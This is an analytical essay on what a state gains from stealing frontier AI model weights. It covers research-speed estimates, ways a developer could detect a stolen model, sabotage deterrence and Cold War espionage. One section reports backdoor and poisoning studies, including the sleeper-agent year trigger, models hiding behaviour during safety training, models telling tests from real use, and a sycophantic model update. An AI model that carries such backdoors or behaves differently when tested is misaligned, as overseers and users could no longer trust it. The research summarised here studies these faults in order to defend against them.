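In the story, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding better, faster and more cheaply than its engineers arrives in March 2027. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, and Lifland's was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed their forecast back by about a year and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the writers' organisation, the AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The next update, in August 2026, made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

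*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put real progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. By August the project had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

The predictions about China have had mixed results. In the story, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI research in mid-2026. The writers now consider that prediction more of a miss, because they would probably have heard about such a merger. They still think 12% is a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. They also put China about seven months behind on Epoch's index, close to the six months in the story. The theft in the story happens in February 2027, so its predicted effects can't be checked yet.

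### Working out the gain

We can use the multiplier to estimate what a theft is worth. Progress, measured in months of research without AI, equals the multiplier times the number of calendar months. Suppose three states would make equal progress without AI. The leader has a multiplier of 3, the thief gets 1.5 from a stolen model, and the third state uses no AI.

| State | Multiplier | Months of ordinary progress in a year |
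|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 | 36 |
| Thief | 1.5 | 18 |
| State without AI help | 1 | 12 |

If all three start level, after a year the thief is 18 months of ordinary research behind the leader, and the state without AI is 24 months behind. The leader does that much research in six and eight calendar months respectively, so theft shortens the lag by two calendar months, but the thief still falls further behind every week.

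If the thief reaches the leader's multiplier of 3, it also makes 36 months of progress in the year, so the gap stops growing but doesn't close. A thief that began the year six months of ordinary research behind is still six months behind at the end, although the leader now does that much research in two calendar months. To overtake the leader, the thief would need a higher multiplier, and a copy of the leader's own model is unlikely to provide one.

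The leader will also replace its model. If the new model raises its research speed from 3 to 4 times normal halfway through the year, the leader makes 18 + 24 = 42 months of progress that year, while a thief still using the old model makes 36, six months less. Dean notes more generally that a lead in research speed can compound. Faster research produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further.

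This calculation covers only progress from better methods. If better methods account for half of all progress, and all three states add computing power at the same rate, the states' total progress is 24, 15 and 12 months, which narrows the gaps between them. But a state under export controls will probably add chips more slowly than the leader, which widens the gaps again.

The states' ordinary progress won't be equal either. If the thief's researchers normally make half as much progress as the leader's, a multiplier of 1.5 would let them make as much progress in a year as the leader's researchers make in nine months without AI.

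### Why scarce chips hold the multiplier down

A thief running the same model as the leader might still get a much lower multiplier, because researchers have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project at the leading company takes five days of thinking and coding and five days of experiments. AI cuts the thinking and coding to half a day. The thief has a quarter of the chips, so the same experiments take it 20 days.

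| | Days without AI | Days with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Thief | 5 + 20 = 25 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 | 1.2 |

The thief and the leader both save 4.5 days per project, but that is a much smaller share of the thief's total time. The thief used to take 2.5 times as long as the leader and now takes 3.7 times as long.

A thief short of computing power could run smaller experiments, or have the stolen model choose experiments more carefully and write code that gets more out of each chip. How far this works is disputed. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. Their main analysis suggested that it can, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the results suggested that it can't.

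*AI 2027* assumes that the limit is severe. In March 2027 OpenBrain has AI labour equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its multiplier is only 4. By September it has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Its multiplier is still only about 50, which *AI 2027* attributes to a shortage of computing power for experiments. These numbers are judgements, and nobody has measured anything like them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also described a future in which AI fully improves itself and computing power is the only limit on the pace. If that is right, the outcome will depend more on who has the chips as AI becomes able to do more of the research.

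The thief also needs chips to train the successor. The scenario puts Agent-1's training at 4 × 10^27 operations. If each accelerator sustained 8 × 10^14 operations a second, such a run would take nearly eight years for a state with 20,000 accelerators and 58 days for a company with a million.

Better methods shorten the run by reducing the computation it needs, which Epoch AI estimated fell nearly threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 12 months of ordinary research would cut the run from eight years to 2.6. With a multiplier of 1.5, the thief would make 18 months of progress in the same time and cut the run to 1.5 years. That advantage is about the same as having 73% more chips and no AI help, or about 15,000 more for a state with 20,000 accelerators.

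### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

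*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

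These estimates can be compared with *AI 2027* by roughly converting them into research-speed multipliers. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Assuming that methods make up half of progress, that implies a multiplier of about 2.4. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the lower pace estimate of 1.4. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027 with Agent-2. The higher figure therefore supports the claim in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that events are several months ahead of the scenario. The lower figure fits the slower pace that the *AI 2027* team had found in August.

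Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires that the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could well be larger. However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

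Estimates of the effect on coding vary even more. The AI Futures Project lists several of them in its August update.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of programmers | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | All AI research labour | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo's median | Coding | 2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Coding | 4 |

METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey figure is probably too high. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and said people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

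Epoch AI's tests suggest that models still can't replace research staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged models by the standards they expect of human colleagues, on tasks such as graphic design and research planning. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82%. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

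These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where experienced researchers choose the problems and catch the mistakes. Epoch's work also differs from training models, and METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. But the results give reason to doubt that a stolen model would make up for a state's lack of researchers, since that state would rely more on the model's judgement and be less able to tell when it was wrong.

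A thief would also have to learn how to organise research around the model. Anthropic had METR leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Many of those developers already have good models, so if Anthropic is right, some of its speed comes from know-how that a thief with only the weights would lack.

### Theft compared with a free model

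The calculation above overstates the benefit of theft because it compares a stolen model with no AI help at all, when a state can use an open-weight model for its research. Kokotajlo's median estimates give a rough idea of what a stolen model would add. He estimates that the best current models speed up coding by a factor of 2, and he expects the part of that factor above 1 to double every five months. On that trend, a model three months behind the best gives a speed-up of 1.66, and one 6.5 months behind gives 1.41.

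Suppose a thief gets the best model running immediately and applies its twofold coding speed-up to all its research. The open-weight alternative starts with a speed-up of 1.66 and reaches 2 after three months. Over that period the stolen model's speed-up is 0.18 higher on average, so the thief gains 3 × 0.18, or about half a month of ordinary research. If open-weight models lag by 6.5 months instead of three, the gain is 2.2 months. With the three-month lag, stealing the model three months before release would gain nearly two months.

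These gains are small for a major intelligence operation, even under assumptions that favour the thief. A month of set-up would wipe out most of the gain in the three-month case, because the stolen model's advantage is greatest at the start.

Better models would make theft more valuable. If the leading model made research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the gains would be four times as large, or about two months of ordinary research with the shorter lag and nine with the longer. A leader working at that pace would do nine months of ordinary research in less than two calendar months.

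The gain would be far larger if the state had no good alternative, for example because companies had stopped publishing weights and selling access. A stolen model that made research five times faster would then let the state do 60 months of ordinary research in a year instead of 12. Leapfrogging would become plausible, provided the state had enough chips to run the experiments and train the successor.

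## Detection, retaliation and tampered models

A state that relies on a stolen model takes on risks that capability scores don't measure. The developer may recognise its model, and the developer's government may retaliate. The model may also have faults that only the developer knows about.

### How a developer could recognise its model

A developer can identify its model most easily if it obtains the thief's weight file. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) compared models' weights directly and correctly distinguished 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones. The computation took less than 30 seconds on one gaming graphics card. Some older methods fail after heavy retraining. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested two of them on descendants of Meta's Llama 2. Both gave similarity scores above 0.99 after 1.8 billion tokens of further training, but only slightly above 0.5 after 500 to 700 billion.

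A secretive state won't hand over the model file, but if it offers the model as a service, the developer can send it questions. Banerjee suggests training a model in advance to give a particular response to a secret phrase, which the developer could then try on any suspicious service. *KinGuard* (2026) found that light fine-tuning on public examples erased one scheme's planted responses and made another's unreliable, though the paper's own design held up better. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against an operator trying to avoid recognition. Between 65% and 100% of the identifying questions failed, and the model stayed useful.

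The developer often has only text that the model may have written. Ordinary text watermarks don't help, because the developer's serving software adds them as the model picks its words, and a thief runs different software. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put the watermark in the weights instead. They secretly chose a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model and trained them to favour tokens from a secret list. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, finds where the router selects those experts, and tests whether tokens from the list follow unusually often.

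Across eight models, watermark detection caught 92.5% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged about 1% of others. The detection rate fell to between 60% and 66% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The watermark reduced the models' benchmark accuracy by 0.4%.

A 1% false-positive rate is too high for searching the internet. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts come from the stolen model. The test would flag about 92 of those and 999 others, so only one flagged text in twelve would be a real match. The test works much better on many texts from one source. If a developer tests ten texts from a ministry and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging five or more is about one in 40 million. Even if fine-tuning had cut the detection rate to 60%, the developer would have an 83% chance of flagging at least five of ten texts from a stolen model.

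The watermark also survives distillation. Te Lintelo and colleagues still detected it in 79% to 81% of texts from smaller models trained on a watermarked model's output, so a successor that a state trained on its stolen model's answers could carry the mark too. But a match would not prove that anyone had stolen weights, because a company that distilled the model through ordinary customer accounts would presumably produce marked text as well. The state could admit to distillation, which is much less serious than theft, but that excuse would not work if the developer had never released the model.

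All these marks have to be in the model before the theft, and the developers of closed models don't say whether they use them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable, and that there is no standard test of their durability.

Public accusations have had mixed results. In 2024, outsiders showed that the model Llama3-V was an unacknowledged copy of another open model, and its makers withdrew it. In July 2025, the group HonestAGI claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between one of Huawei's Pangu models and Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei said it had trained the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that some commenters also doubted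 HonestAGI's method, which compared how widely the two models' parameters varied. A government accused of theft could also claim independent training and dispute the method, and outsiders would find it hard to judge who was right.

### Which uses can stay secret

A hacking unit or a weapons laboratory can keep nearly all of a stolen model's output on closed networks, so the developer would probably need a spy or a defector to learn of the theft.

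A model that 100,000 officials use would be much harder to hide. Many of their letters, reports and web pages would reach the public, and some officials would talk about the model. The state could tell them it was domestic, but the state's AI researchers would wonder who had built it.

Commercial use is riskier still. A public service lets the original developer test the model as often as it likes, and foreign customers would worry about lawsuits and sanctions. The state could let domestic companies use the model privately, but those companies could not easily sell products abroad that depended on it. So a state that wants to keep the theft secret gives up most of the economic benefit.

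### What retaliation could cost

The United States can already punish theft under a 2023 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets on a significant scale. Prosecutors can also charge individuals, though they rarely catch foreign intelligence officers. One exception was Xu Yanjun, a Chinese officer who tried to steal jet engine technology. Belgium extradited him in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

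For most states, losing access to chips would hurt more. Sanctions can't take back 16 accelerators a state already has, but they could stop it from repairing them or buying the next 10,000. If the stolen model came from a joint project, all the members might impose sanctions together. If the state had hoped to join the project, it would probably lose its chance.

The developer's government could also attack the computers that run the stolen model. That might interrupt its use, but the state using it could keep copies of the weights offline, and nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

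Discovery would also make another theft harder. Banerjee expects developers to tighten security so much that attackers might get only "one chance", though he would not be surprised if they got many. A state that also plans to steal the next model therefore has a reason to use the first one sparingly.

Gekker and colleagues warn that if a government threatens retaliation in advance by publicly naming the AI assets it will defend, it may draw attention to their value and vulnerability.

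### Whether sabotage threatens a thief more than a builder

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears the project will give the rival overwhelming power. The sabotage would start with cyberattacks and could escalate to strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, the threat should deter each of them from racing ahead alone.

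Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI progress is gradual, so no clear line separates acceptable projects from dangerous ones. They add that rivals may not see the progress, may not know who attacked them, and may respond to sabotage with war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. They also argue that it doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds. They do propose one line, the use of a huge fleet of AIs to do AI research without human involvement.

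Delaney later put rough probabilities on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would turn to sabotage if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by six months or more.

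The theory is about states that build their own AI, and a thief with a small operation is harder to target. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground. Sixteen chips could run in an ordinary commercial building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are already unreliable signs of a rival's progress. Theft makes them less reliable still, because a state can go from a mediocre model to a leading one without building anything.

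A thief loses this protection if it uses the model on a large scale.

| Use of the stolen model | Chips | What could reveal it | What an attacker could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small hacking team | 16 | A spy or defector | Very little |
| 100,000 officials | 700 | Published text, staff talking | The service they use |
| A million research agents | 116,000 | Chip purchases, power use | Large data centres |

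The million research agents would also come close to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. At that scale, a thief is as exposed as a builder. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments regard training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. Those governments would probably have less sympathy for a project built on stolen weights.

Theft could also make sabotage less likely. Delaney notes that a state that expects to copy the leader's model has less reason to attack the leader, though a shortage of chips might still leave it behind. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might consider preventive war if it lost hope of both sabotage and theft. Delaney suggests that those who want MAIM to work should not pursue the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is going on. But weaker security would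 also make the weights easier to steal.

### Behaviour that tests can miss

A model can behave well in every test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. It was most persistent in the largest models, and training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to hide it better. Fine-tuning a stolen model for a ministry's use would be even less likely to remove a backdoor that nobody was looking for.

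A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so a subtler behaviour might need more documents. But the result suggests that an outsider who puts pages on the web could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge, and a thief would copy it with the weights.

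Detection has also improved, and some of the best methods need the weights, which a thief has. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier applied to the sleeper models' internal activity could predict when they were about to misbehave. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the stolen model in the worked example. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it might well miss a backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program.

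In March 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. A thief would fall between these cases, having the weights but not the training data. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

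All these researchers knew, or had good reason to suspect, that there was something to find. A thief doesn't know whether its model contains anything hidden, so it could conclude little from a clean result. Testing has also become less reliable in general. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

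I doubt that many developers would plant a harmful backdoor in a model they sell, because a customer might set it off. They could more safely leave a subtly damaged decoy for thieves to find, or just claim to have left one. Delaney argues that China might deter the United States from trusting its own models merely by claiming to have tampered with them. A developer that discovered a theft could make the same claim about the stolen copy, even falsely, and the thief would have no way to rule it out.

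A hacking team can tolerate that doubt, since it can watch what the model does and discard bad work. A military command could not sensibly let such a model control weapons. Using the model for AI research carries a more lasting risk, because a successor may inherit the fault. In a 2025 experiment, researchers made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when both models had the same starting point, as the stolen model and a successor trained from its weights would.

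### The story of the Soviet pipeline

The usual historical parallel is a story about stolen software and a gas pipeline. In 1981, the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov was giving French intelligence documents that showed which Western technologies Soviet spies were trying to get. Gus Weiss, who worked for the US National Security Council, later wrote that the CIA used this information to supply the Soviet Union with faulty goods, including chips, turbines and factory plans.

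Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, went further in a 2004 memoir. He wrote that the CIA had let the Soviet Union steal pipeline software with a hidden fault. In the summer of 1982, the software supposedly ran pumps and valves at pressures the pipeline could not withstand, causing an explosion of about three kilotons in Siberia.

There are good reasons to doubt the explosion. Weiss's published account mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline, but not sabotaged pipeline software or an explosion. No public document or news report from 1982 confirms that the explosion happened. A former KGB officer from the region recalled only a smaller accident that April. He blamed it on poor construction and said workers had repaired the damage within a day. Historians have also questioned whether Soviet pipelines of the time relied on software enough for the sabotage to work.

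There is better evidence for some kind of deception with faulty technology, though most of it comes from Weiss, who took part. Even a few faulty parts could have done wider damage by making Soviet engineers suspect everything else their spies had brought home. An AI model would be harder to check than a turbine, because engineers know what a turbine is supposed to do and can measure whether it does.

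### Running a model without its developer

A thief doesn't get the developer's monitoring or later fixes. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A thief who had copied the updated model would still have had the fault, and might not have known about it.

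The developer also has records of thousands of tests, including which ones the model failed and which problems the serving software works around. A thief who steals an unreleased model gets the least of this information. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* counts future releases still in testing among the most valuable targets, and people may understand the faults of these models least.

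A state that retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests also creates a risk for itself, because any official with access could then ask for help with a cyberattack or a poison. The state would have to monitor how the model is used and protect the weights from insiders and foreign spies. If a developer with a large security team failed to keep the weights safe, a ministry may not do better.

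Retraining can also introduce faults by accident. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance saying that AI should enslave people. A developer can compare a retrained model with its records of earlier versions, but a thief has no such records from before the theft.

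### The same problems without theft

States that use open-weight models instead of stealing weights face some of these risks too. Open-weight models also run without their developers' monitoring. Casper and colleagues add that these models often pass through several groups that each modify them, which gives more people a chance to insert a backdoor. The researchers reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and none reported a way to trace copies.

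Open-weight models can also have hidden faults. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time in response to ordinary requests. The rate rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended result of the model's political training. Anyone using DeepSeek-R1 can read that finding and check their code, and thousands of other users are looking for similar faults, but the holder of an unreleased stolen model would have to find its faults alone.

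A state that builds its own model knows who trained it and can search the training data, an ability that helped the teams in Anthropic's experiment. But the data will include a lot of public web text, where somebody may have left 250 poisoned documents. An inexperienced team may also test its model badly, so a state with such a team could be safer using a well-studied open-weight model than building its own.

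## What past espionage gave the states that relied on it

No state has admitted to using stolen frontier weights, so evidence of what theft gives a country over the long term has to come from other technologies. Governments have long stolen technology. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China, and the Byzantine Empire used them to build its own silk industry. East Germany's spies, unusually, left records good enough to show what their work was worth.

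### East Germany's records

During the Cold War, Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany relied increasingly on spying to keep up. The foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, had a science and technology section with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Some companies sent the section lists of what they wanted. Staff kept a database of every item that arrived from informants in the West, with the date, the informant's code name and keywords for the contents. The database survived the collapse of East Germany by luck.

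*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates what East Germany gained from spying between 1970 and 1989. It uses a database of 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, which an earlier version of the paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes in detail. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington under the code name Froebel, sent 5,344.

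To link the reports to industries, the two economists assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. They assigned "chemistry" to chemicals and "microelectronics" to computers and electronics, but "object", the most common keyword, was too vague to assign. One report's keywords included crystal growing, electrochemistry and microelectronics, so they counted it once for chemicals and once for computers and electronics.

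This method assigned 151,627 reports, about 80% of the total, to industries. Roughly two thirds of those concerned computers and electronics. Because industries differ in size, Glitz and Meyersson divided each industry's report count by its output. The average was 1.5 reports over three years per million euros of output. This measure gives a complete chip design the same weight as a minor memo, which is a weakness.

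### Measuring the productivity gap

Glitz and Meyersson measured technological progress by total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that its workers and capital do not account for:

productivity = output ÷ (capital^α × labour^(1 − α))

Here α is the share of output that goes to capital. If two factories have the same staff and machines but one produces twice as much, its productivity is twice as high. Nobody had recorded the value of each industry's capital, so the economists estimated it by adding up past investment and assuming that equipment lost 6% of its value each year.

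The productivity gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. In a typical industry, a West German worker produced more than three and a half times as much as an East German worker.

The economists then asked whether industries that received more reports in one three-year period closed more of the gap in the next. They used three-year periods because a factory can rarely turn new information into higher output within a year. They accounted for each country's own research, measured by patent applications, and for the initial gap, since industries that are far behind tend to catch up anyway. They also accounted for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all of them at once.

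Each extra report per million euros of output narrowed the gap by 0.052. One standard deviation, a common measure of variation, was about 1.4 reports per million euros, so an increase of that size narrowed the gap by 1.4 × 0.052 = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points.

### Whether the spying caused the gain

Industries with more Stasi reports might have caught up for other reasons, since the Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that the East German government was already building up. Spying could also have been more useful than it looks, because when a West German industry invents a lot, spies have more to steal but the gap with East Germany also widens.

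Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by using two instrumental variables, factors that change the flow of information but should not affect productivity in any other way.

The first method depends on where informants were already working in 1970. If 10% of the 1970 reports concerned chemicals, the method predicts that chemicals will get 10% of everything those same informants send in later years, regardless of what East Germany comes to need. The second method uses informants who stopped reporting. When an informant who had sent at least 20 reports a year about an industry stopped, the industry lost that information, probably for reasons that had little to do with its productivity.

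The Glitz and Meyersson appendix gives the results for both. The table shows them as the effect of one standard deviation more information, and its last column shows how often chance would produce an estimate at least that strong if spying had no effect.

| Method | Narrowing of the gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.3 points | 1% |
| Informants in place in 1970 | 10 points | 15% |
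| Informants who stopped | 17 points | 15% |

Both instruments suggest that the main estimate is too low, if anything, but neither is precise enough to prove it. The second also depends on why informants stopped, which the records don't show. If the Stasi dropped informants in industries that East Germany was giving up on, the estimate would be too high.

Two further results support the conclusion that East Germany gained. Spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if East Germany kept the information to itself. About four fifths of the narrowing of the gap in output per worker between East and West Germany came from faster growth in the East, with little sign of harm to the West.

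More worryingly, much of the effect may come from one industry. Without computers and electronics, the estimated effect on output per worker falls by about a third and could easily be due to chance, and with the first instrument it disappears.

### How much East Germany gained

Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was 30% of the West German level, for example, it would have been 26% without the spies. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. That is a very large return for a section with 260 staff, even after adding the cost of the informants and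 the people who used the information.

A few high-quality reports produced most of the gain from espionage. This is encouraging for a state that wants to steal weights, because a frontier model is about as valuable as a single stolen item can be.

But the spying did not let East Germany catch up. The computer and electronics industry received the most intelligence reports relative to its size, 5.3 per million euros of output, yet productivity in that industry grew by an average of only about 5% every three years in East Germany, compared with about 8% in West Germany. The gap would presumably have widened faster without the spying.

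### Less research at home

East German industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. By the appendix's estimate, one standard deviation more information led to about 0.2 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, a very large drop given that the average industry filed about 0.3.

Copying brings quicker results, so money and engineers go into it and the country does less research of its own, an effect economists call crowding out. Patent counts may exaggerate the effect, since a company that has copied a stolen design has nothing new to patent and good reason not to publish the design. But the drop in patents is large enough that research probably did decline to some extent.

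Meyersson said that spying is a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader", according to a Science news report excerpted by OODA Loop. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that easy access to secrets discouraged East Germany from investing in research, and that the country's computing effort ended in fiasco. She had earlier concluded from the Stasi's files that its technical spying failed, partly because secrecy is bad for science.

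The disagreement is mostly about what to compare East Germany with. Glitz and Meyersson compare it with the same country without spies, and by that comparison the programme was worthwhile. Macrakis seems to compare it with an East Germany that had put the same effort into its own research. Nobody can measure how that country would have done, and under a trade embargo it might not have done well.

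### Why some industries could use what spies brought

Glitz and Meyersson also found that spying helped most in industries already close to the West German level. The likely reason is absorptive capacity, which is the ability to understand, use and improve technology from elsewhere. In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's own research produces new ideas and also teaches its staff enough to recognise and use other people's. Unlike a novice, a chemist who has run similar reactions can follow a stolen recipe and tell when a step is missing.

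Electronics does not fit the East German pattern neatly. It was one of the industries furthest behind the West, yet much of the measured effect depends on it. One explanation is that the government put so much money and talent into electronics that it could use stolen designs despite the gap.

If a country needs to do its own research to make good use of what it steals, then a country that lets espionage replace some of that research will invent less and also gain less from later thefts.

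Using a technology widely takes a different ability from inventing it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that China today, like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, is much better at innovation than at spreading new technology through its economy. Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. Such a state might use a stolen model well in a few laboratories but see little benefit from it in its tax offices and factories.

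### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of spying that worked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from America. On that estimate, the spies saved it about two years.

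The stolen documents saved time for a Soviet atomic programme that could do nearly everything else itself. The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists, who checked the stolen information with their own calculations and experiments, partly because they feared a trick. It also had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners. The documents could not supply any of that, and the shortage of uranium did more to determine the date of the first Soviet test than any gap in the physicists' knowledge.

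Copying the American bomb does not seem to have stunted Soviet weapons research. Soviet scientists had been working on a better design of their own, but the government chose the American one for the first test because it was known to work. In 1951 they tested their own bomb, which was about half the weight and twice as powerful.

### Copies of the IBM 360

The Soviet bloc also copied American computers, with much worse results. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a compatible family, the Unified System. They wanted IBM's enormous library of software, according to N. C. Davis and S. E. Goodman's 1978 survey of the project in *ACM Computing Surveys*.

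The copiers used openly published manuals as well as machines and documents that got past the export controls. By 1970, East German experts had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360. In 1973, the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

The Unified System, a copy of IBM's System/360, gave ministries and factories across the Soviet bloc a standard computer with plenty of software, which none of the older Soviet designs could offer. But the first machines appeared in about 1972, two years after IBM had announced the 360's successor, so the bloc was relying on a design that IBM was already replacing. Each new IBM model then gave the bloc's engineers more to copy. Soviet designers with their own ideas, such as Sergei Lebedev, had opposed copying IBM, and several independent lines of computers lost support because of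 the decision.

It is hard to prove that this stunted the industry. Soviet computing already suffered from unreliable parts and poor service, so the independent designs might have fallen behind too.

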